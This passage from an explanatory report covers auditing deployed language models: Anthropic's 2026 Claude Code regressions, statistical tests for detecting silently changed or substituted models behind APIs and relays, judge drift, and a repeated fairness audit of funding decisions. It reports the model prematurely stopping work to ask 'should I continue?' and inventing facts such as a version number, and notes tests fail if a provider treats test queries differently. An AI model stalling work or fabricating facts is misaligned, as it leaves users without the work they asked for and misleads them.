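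Auditors can sometimes recover the teacher's hidden prompt instead. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that roughly reconstructs the prompt from the numbers, even for datasets that barely changed the student. That could alert an auditor to a suspicious dataset, but they would still have to test the student to see whether it had picked up the trait.

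For the same reason, a provider's evaluation of a base model doesn't carry over to a version that a customer has fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version has different weights, and its behaviour can depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt used in training as well as on the examples. Whatever the law requires, companies that fine-tune a model need to repeat the safety tests on the finished version, including questions far from its intended use. They should also use the prompts and formats of the actual product. If the invented lender fine-tuned a model to return decisions as JSON, the model could pass a set of ordinary chat questions but fail the same questions in the JSON template.

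## Three overlapping changes: Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. The tool combines a Claude model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's prompt, lets it read and edit files, and keeps the session history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its default settings. As with Grok, the model's weights were not at fault. The changes also affected the related products Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not customers who called the models through the API with their own software.

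### What the three changes did

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code sends this setting with each request to control how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes more time and tokens. The default was high when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks.

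Anthropic announced this change in a dialog inside the product. Two days later Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained on X how to change the setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Most users stayed on medium, even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April and called the original decision the wrong trade-off.

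The second change concerned the model's earlier reasoning. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness resends the session's history each time, normally including the reasoning behind earlier steps. To avoid processing the same text again, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity. The next message then takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance, because the history has to be processed again. In an extreme example from Cherny, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one message sent after an idle hour in a 900,000-token session uses up a significant part of that allowance.

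On 26 March Anthropic shipped an update meant to reduce that cost. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to drop the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well. If a programmer came back and sent five messages, then by the fifth the model should have had the reasoning behind its four previous replies, but it received only the latest block. The history still showed that it had edited a file, but not why. If the programmer sent a message while the model was in the middle of a step, the reasoning for that step disappeared too.

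The bug also used extra tokens. A cache can be reused only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one, so deleting old reasoning made the cache unusable from that point on. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after finding that it lowered results on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Anthropic hasn't explained why results fell, but the notes a model writes between steps may also help it with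 later steps.

Anthropic knew that the first change would reduce quality somewhat, and told users about it. It shipped the other two as improvements, without realising that either was a regression.

### Why the complaints didn't match

The changes overlapped in time but reached different users. The table shows which changes a user who always ran the latest version would have encountered.

| User | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–19 April |
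|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, short sessions | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | None | None | Length limit |
| Default effort, sessions left idle | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, lost history | Lost history | None | Length limit |
| Effort set to high, short sessions | None | None | None | None | Length limit |
| Effort set to high, sessions left idle | None | Lost history | Lost history | None | Length limit |
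| Own software through the API | None | None | None | None | None |

On 1 April, a programmer who had set effort to high and worked in short sessions would have had no problem, and might have told a colleague who did that their prompts were at fault. Someone who raised the effort in mid-March and saw an improvement could have lost it on 26 March and concluded that the setting had stopped working. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new model and a new prompt at the same time.

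None of the three changes explains a fault that a user saw between 10 and 15 April on an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. The fix came in a new release, so some users may still have been running the buggy version. Others may have seen normal variation, or a fault that isn't on Anthropic's list.

Averages over all users hide this kind of problem. If a bug affected one session in ten and raised the failure rate in those sessions from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall rate would rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. An engineer would need about 6,500 sessions from before the change and as many from after it to detect that rise reliably, according to the formula used earlier for separate samples. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

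### How the faults got past the checks

The tests had measured a small loss in performance from the lower effort setting, and Anthropic judged it acceptable. But performance can fall slightly on most tasks while falling sharply on the hardest ones.

The caching bug got through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. An automated test that opens a new session and runs it without a break never reaches the one-hour threshold. Idle sessions are routine for some heavy users, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, counted 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

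Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is a fairly weak test, because the engineers already knew the code had a bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

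Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a regression. During the investigation, engineers ran further line-by-line ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One of those evaluations showed the 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If Anthropic had run 20 on one model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 64 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 would give a false alarm for both models would have been only about 5 per cent, if the two models' results were independent. The agreement between the models therefore matters more than the size of the drop, though Anthropic hasn't named the evaluation or said how many questions it contains.

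Deleting a line from the full prompt measures the line's effect alongside the rest of that prompt. This was enough to justify removing it. Anthropic says the line caused problems in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have been harmless in an earlier prompt, and another line could cause the same problems in a later one.

### What a customer's logs could show

Two customers published evidence of their own three weeks before Anthropic's report. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April. The complaint was based on 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik, who had Claude produce the analysis from his logs, posted the full text under the username benvanik (2026), in *Extended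 Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

For each session, Claude Code saves a file on the user's computer that records the prompts, tool calls and token usage, as Pearce explains in a guide to the format. The analysis could use these files to reconstruct what the model did before each edit.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
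| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is better evidence than a memory of how well January went, because it has dates and counts actions. But Vanik's work changed over the same weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. The number of files read per edit also seems to depend heavily on the task, since it fell from 21.8 in the first, partial week of the logs to 6.3 in the second, when, according to the analysis, nothing was wrong.

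The most quoted figure is weaker evidence. It comes from a script Vanik wrote to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" that the model used when it stopped work early. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik added each phrase after an incident, so it could hardly have caught anything before the incidents began. The total also doesn't match its breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

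Between 5 and 12 March the readable reasoning disappeared from Vanik's logs, and the analysis linked this to the fall in quality. Cherny replied on 6 April in *Issue*, a discussion of the complaint on Hacker News, that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the reasoning and had not reduced it. Whether that is right can't be determined from the logs, but they do contain a "signature" for each block of reasoning, whose length closely tracked the length of the text while both were visible (a correlation of 0.971). By that estimate, median reasoning had already fallen by 67 per cent in late February, before the text disappeared. Cherny didn't dispute the fall, and pointed to the lower effort setting and to "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason.

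The analysis also inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times, because the ratio between the best and worst hours of the day had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. But the figure for the best hour, 1 am, was based on only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 am, which had 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

Many users shared the suspicion. Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it had denied to Axios that the effort change was tied to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic said the caching change was partly about cost. That is not the same as deliberately rationing quality, and Vanik's logs are not good evidence that Anthropic did so.

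The dates of Anthropic's three changes fit the analysis poorly, although InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match. Files read per edit had dropped to about three by the second half of February, before any of the changes. The analysis's author wrote in the *Issue* thread that the sessions ran at maximum effort, in which case the new default wouldn't have affected them. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the length limit came two weeks after they ended. Anthropic's report supports the general complaint that Claude Code had got worse in March and confirms that losing reasoning leads to forgetfulness and odd choices, but it doesn't explain why Vanik's results began to worsen in February.

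A fourth fault may be part of the explanation. Cherny, posting as bcherny, told another user who had sent in five transcripts that every request had gone out at high effort, but that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, while another got similarly poor results. Anthropic's report of 23 April doesn't mention the problem.

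Cherny could diagnose those transcripts because Anthropic's records held the effort value and the amount of reasoning for each turn, while the customer had only the wrong answers. The GitHub complaint included a request that Anthropic return the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, which would let customers monitor the amount of reasoning without seeing the text. Customers would also have to keep their logs. According to the analysis, Claude Code deletes them after 20 days by default, and most of Vanik's January files were already gone.

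### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before, caused by three faults in the serving software and hardware rather than the harness. The first was a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent back there, and the fault could affect one person for a week without a colleague noticing any problem.

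The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. In late August it corrupted the output of three models, for example by adding stray characters. The third was a hidden bug in the compiler that prepares code for the same chips. It interfered with the step that selects the most probable tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, so requests to the same model name could get good answers on one kind and bad answers on another.

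The incident record in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) confirms that these faults also reached API customers. A deployer with a fixed snapshot and its own harness was exposed in 2025 but safe in 2026. The full explanation came late in both years, 43 days after the first fault began in 2025 and 50 days after the first change in 2026. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not a detailed account several weeks later.

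After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports. These may have helped a little, since in 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the API and the serving layer were sound. But its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described, this time because the faults were in the harness. The programmer Mike Hearn had criticised the 2025 report for an apparent absence of unit tests, but the 2026 caching bug passed the unit tests Anthropic had in place.

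### Whether the new remedies have worked

Anthropic made a longer list of promises in the April report. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue the line-by-line ablations, and limit instructions written for one model to that model. It also said more staff would use the exact public version, and that changes that might reduce quality would get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

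The prompt evaluations are the most convincing measure on Anthropic's list, because a wider set of evaluations did detect the length limit's effect. A longer trial alone would have done little, since the prompt line that set the limit had already been tested for several weeks. Wider staff use of the public version might not have exposed the caching bug, because the display change hid the bug there too. A test that moves the clock forward an hour mid-session would have checked for the bug more directly, but the list doesn't include one.

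A gradual rollout can also serve as an A/B test, which would have made all three effects easier to isolate. But as with GPT-4o, an auditor could not determine a customer's configuration from the date alone and would need a record of which group each customer was in.

Some users doubted that Anthropic had fully undone the third change. InfoQ reports that one of them found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April, and got better results with a script that counteracted them. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the ones Anthropic said it had removed, so Anthropic may still have fully reversed the change. It is also unclear what caused the improvement, because the script countered five behaviours at once.

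There is little later evidence on whether the promises were kept. In notes on a July 2026 talk with the Claude Code team, Willison reports that Anthropic had recently cut the system prompt by 80 per cent, a far larger edit than the line that caused the problems in April. People still reviewed critical changes, while automated review handled more of the product's outer layers. New features went to Anthropic's employees first, and the company released those that employees kept using. This is a sensible way to choose features, but it means that staff still run a different version from the public at least some of the time. People may also keep using a tool even if its work gets slightly worse.

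Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code was very detailed by November. One entry records that the model's design guidance now treats two typefaces as good defaults. A customer whose web pages suddenly looked different could trace the change to that entry. The entry doesn't give the guidance's wording or any test results, so the customer would still have to find out what else the new guidance had altered.

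## Detecting a changed model from the outside

Anthropic could trace the Claude Code faults because it had the prompts, the code and the request logs. An API customer has little besides the model's answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests that can detect a changed model from those answers, and some cost a few dollars a year or less to run. These tests are much better at detecting a change than at showing what changed or whether it matters.

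### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing a saved answer with a new answer to the same question a month later does not reliably show whether the model has changed. At ordinary temperatures, the software draws each token at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers. Its answers often differ at a temperature of zero too, because of how computers add numbers.

A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model's token scores come from a huge number of such sums.

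*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can change the answer. In one experiment, the company asked a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

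In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more common explanation, which is that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' experiment is good evidence against this as the main cause, but the paper's measurements don't depend on it. Yuan and colleagues ran models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the accuracy didn't vary. Answers tended to diverge where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied, and one different token early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

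An auditor can't tell from a single pair of answers whether they differ because the service was busy, which is normal noise, or because the model was moved to different chips, which is a change of configuration.

### A permutation test by hand

The auditor needs to compare two sets of answers and test whether both could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It measures how surprising the observed difference would be if nothing had changed.

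Suppose an auditor sends the same prompt to an API four times in January and four times in March. The API reports log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of possible next tokens. A log probability of −0.52, for example, means a probability of 59 per cent.

| Request | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| January 2 | −0.51 | −1.21 |
| January 3 | −0.52 | −1.19 |
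| January 4 | −0.55 | −1.20 |
| March 1 | −0.54 | −1.11 |
| March 2 | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| March 3 | −0.58 | −1.10 |
| March 4 | −0.59 | −1.13 |

The average for "Yes" moves from −0.52 to −0.57, a difference of 0.05. The average for "No" moves from −1.20 to −1.115, a difference of 0.085. The test statistic is the mean of the two differences, 0.0675.

If nothing changed, the labels "January" and "March" are arbitrary, and any of the 70 ways of dividing the eight requests into two groups of four is equally valid. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a statistic of at least 0.0675. Only two do, the real division and the same division with the labels swapped. Every other division mixes the months, so neither the difference for "No" nor the difference for "Yes" exceeds 0.055. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and an auditor who uses the conventional 5 per cent level concludes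 that the model has changed.

With "Yes" alone, the test would not have reached that significance level. Swapping the readings of −0.54 and −0.55 between the groups gives an even larger difference, so four of the 70 divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value is 0.057. Using more tokens or more requests makes a change easier to detect. Ten requests in each group allow 184,756 divisions, so software usually tries a random sample of them.

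### Comparing whole texts

Many APIs return only text, so a test needs some way to measure how far apart two collections of texts are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 × E[k(old, new)]

Here E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 20, and an old and a new answer match at only 17. Before any rescaling, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It would be close to zero if the model hadn't changed. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

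In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that had been compressed to lower precision or altered to add a statistical watermark to their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts did not involve code.

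They then tested four of Meta's Llama models as sold by nine companies in summer 2024. This gave 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as served by one company. Because Meta publishes the weights, the team could run the original models and use their answers as the reference. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit original, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter a model's output. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and says that no company saw the results in advance.

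Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks at GPT-4.1's price add up to $146 a year. For a closed model such as GPT-4.1, the auditor can't run the original weights and has to use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference. The test can then show that the model has changed since that sample, but not that the provider was serving the right model to begin with.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can also use the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks whether the API's tokens rank as expected among the copy's probabilities.

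### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities contain far more information than the sampled token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. The method repeats this request, averages the log probabilities for each token and runs the permutation test above. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it is given the lowest value on that list. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

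The team made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The first two scores have overlapping margins of error, but the algebra questions would cost $332 a year. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, because a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step in the one model they measured.

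The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 (23 per cent) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Because the test uses only the first token, it can miss a change that affects only later text, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

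The team monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, which fits the company's statement that it doesn't silently change models in its API.

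The live alarm was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It went off only if the statistic was above 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single step of fine-tuning would probably not have triggered it, so the result for OpenAI is evidence only against large changes.

### Prompts on the border

The same group later got similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Their method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. Under the temperature formula from the start of the report, two tokens that both score 2.000 each appear half the time. Suppose an update raises one score to 2.001. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 50.02 per cent, which would take an impractical number of samples to detect. At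 a temperature of 0.0001, it rises above 99.99 per cent. A prompt for which one token leads by a wide margin wouldn't reveal the update, because at low temperature that token would appear almost every time both before and after.

Exact ties ought to be almost impossible, but rounding and the noise from batching make them common in practice. The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
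2. Send each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. To check for a change, send five border inputs three times each and compare the results with the record.

With only three repeats, an unchanged model choosing between two exactly tied tokens will still give the same one every time with a probability of 25 per cent, so the method averages over several prompts. In tests on nine open models, it scored 0.90 on the same scale as before, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. It scored 0.87 on models with one step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

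Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints and found border inputs for 78 per cent of them. They could not test two others that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible word comes too late. The method needs a temperature at or near zero, so in this form it wouldn't work on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which did not let users set the temperature at launch.

In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many weights. Two more may have been related to another redirection in the changelog. The other five had no public explanation. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability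 study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarms.

### Resellers that substitute models

Some customers buy access to a model through a reseller, or relay, that forwards their requests to the company running it. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial relays that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the relays, using a tool that compares each endpoint's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the relays, for instance, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 per cent of the time, which would account for less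 than one of the 11.

A model that the tool identified as the right one could still perform much worse than the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent, while the version from each of the three services scored about 37 per cent, yet the tool identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The services may have served the real model with different settings, but the test can't establish that. Different models can also have similar scores on some benchmarks. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two points of the real one on a set of science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing on known substitutions, and it missed 19 per cent of them.

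Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, propose a cheaper test that asks for simple choices, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models have favourites, and the favourites differ. The auditor first puts five such questions to the official API 1,000 times each and stores the counts. An audit then puts each question to the relay 50 times and compares the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare frequencies. This produces five p-values, which the method combines as follows:

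T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

The formula gives great weight to one strong result. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, although their average is 0.4. This is useful when two models have the same favourite colour but different favourite numbers.

An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model. The team tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 recent models. The audit reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time for the four claimed models whose results they broke down by budget.

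The stored counts can also help identify the substitute. In simulations, ten answers per question were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 99.9 per cent of the time, though the method can't identify a substitute that isn't on the list. If a relay sends only some requests to the cheap model, the method estimates the proportion. With an even split and 50 answers per question, the typical error was about 6 percentage points. A fault that affects some accounts more than others may be harder to find. Anthropic's "sticky" routing error of 2025, for example, might never have affected an auditor's account.

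The test is very sensitive to settings, even when the model stays the same. When Miao and colleagues added a persona to the prompt, told the model to prefer certain options or made similarly large changes, the test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. Some minor changes, including a neutral system prompt and a shorter output limit, also often led to a rejection for three of the four models. Someone who wants to accuse a relay of fraud would consider these rejections false alarms, but they are correct detections for an auditor interested in configuration drift.

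None of these methods is reliable if a provider recognises test queries and treats them differently from ordinary ones.

### Checking every hour

An auditor who runs a test at the 5 per cent level every hour will get about 438 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the test then takes longer to detect changes or misses small ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central trade-off in monitoring. In the log-probability study, the alarm was triggered only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also at least 1.0.

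Many companies monitor their products with a "judge", a second model that scores the answers. Li (2026) says in *Who Drifted* that they often check the judge by comparing its recent scores with human ones and repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation. In Li's experiments, this procedure raised an alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. Of the 60 times it appeared to detect a real change, 16 came before the change had happened.

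A better approach works like a series of bets. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly. The auditor starts with an imaginary pound and bets that accuracy has fallen. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.8, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. At 80 per cent accuracy the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Under Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 pound and makes fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, however long they play. So the auditor can check after every question and raise the alarm at 20 pounds, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm over the whole period.

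If accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the money grows by about 20 per cent per question, turning 1 pound into 20 in about 16 questions. A fall to 77 per cent is much harder to detect. The auditor would lose money with these stakes, and even with the best stakes would need about 1,100 questions to reach 20 pounds. Since nobody knows the size of a fall in advance, practical methods adjust the bets as data arrive. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the idea to free text, where the auditor can't describe the usual distribution with a simple formula.

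### From an alarm to an explanation

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences that no user would notice. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between endpoints with the gap in accuracy on a set of coding problems, and the distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because both were bad at the task in different ways.

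An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption by treating the difference as too big to ignore until the data show that it is smaller than some margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for the maximum mean discrepancy. They suit a deployer deciding whether an update is safe to accept. But someone has to choose the margin, and it is hard to tell how many wrong loan decisions a given distance between texts corresponds to. The practical solution is to run a lightweight test first and, if it detects a change, run a fixed set of tasks like those in the 2023 ChatGPT study.

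Finding the cause of a change is even harder than detecting it, because a new checkpoint, an edited system prompt and a different chip can all shift the same probabilities. The judge may also have changed, since it is itself a model behind an API. To check for this, Li has the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The product can't affect those answers, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, and the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

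The invented lender from earlier could narrow down the cause in a similar way, if its contract allows the tests, by running one cheap test with a bare prompt and another with its full system prompt. The engineer's new line on 10 February would affect only the second test. The provider's new checkpoint on 3 March would probably affect both, so the lender would know that the change was on the provider's side. It still wouldn't know whether the provider had changed the weights, the precision or the serving software. If the weights were public, the lender could run the likely alternatives and see which one matched. With a closed model, it would have to ask the provider, and two of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues asked did not reply.

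## A fairness audit repeated after a year

A deployer who detects that a model has changed must still check whether it now treats people differently. Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models from five providers acted as venture capitalists and decided whether to fund start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. On the main pitch, every model favoured founders from famous universities, though by varying amounts. By the second audit, only one of the four original models was still available through the service Facchini had first used.

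### How the experiment worked

The main pitch described an AI tool for learning languages. The model replied with a decision and, if the decision was to invest, an amount in euros. Facchini used a factorial design, which covers every combination of the varied features. The 216 founder profiles combined two genders, six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of university and three countries. Each model assessed every profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

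The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and their counterparts were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Every name appeared equally often with each of the six, so a preference for Harvard over Utah can't come from the founders' names. The test covered four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October, six models assessed the main pitch and five other pitches, including ones for a bookkeeping tool and a physiotherapy app, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

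Facchini measured each effect as Cohen's d, a difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

d = (mean amount for elite founders − mean amount for other founders) / standard deviation

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so the gap was 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a non-elite one 63 per cent of the time. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair.

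The 5,400 answers in a run involve only 36 names, so they are not independent evidence. A comparison of French with White American founders has six names on each side, and one unusual name can distort it. Leaving out a single name changed some of the origin effects by as much as 0.19. Facchini therefore tested each effect in two ways. The call-level test treats every answer as separate, and a significant result means that the effect would probably recur with the same 36 names. The name-level test groups the answers by name to check whether the effect would probably also appear with other names of the same kind. This second test is stricter and more useful, since real applicants have other names. However, nobody checked whether people would associate these 36 names with the intended groups.

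### GPT-4.1 after twelve months

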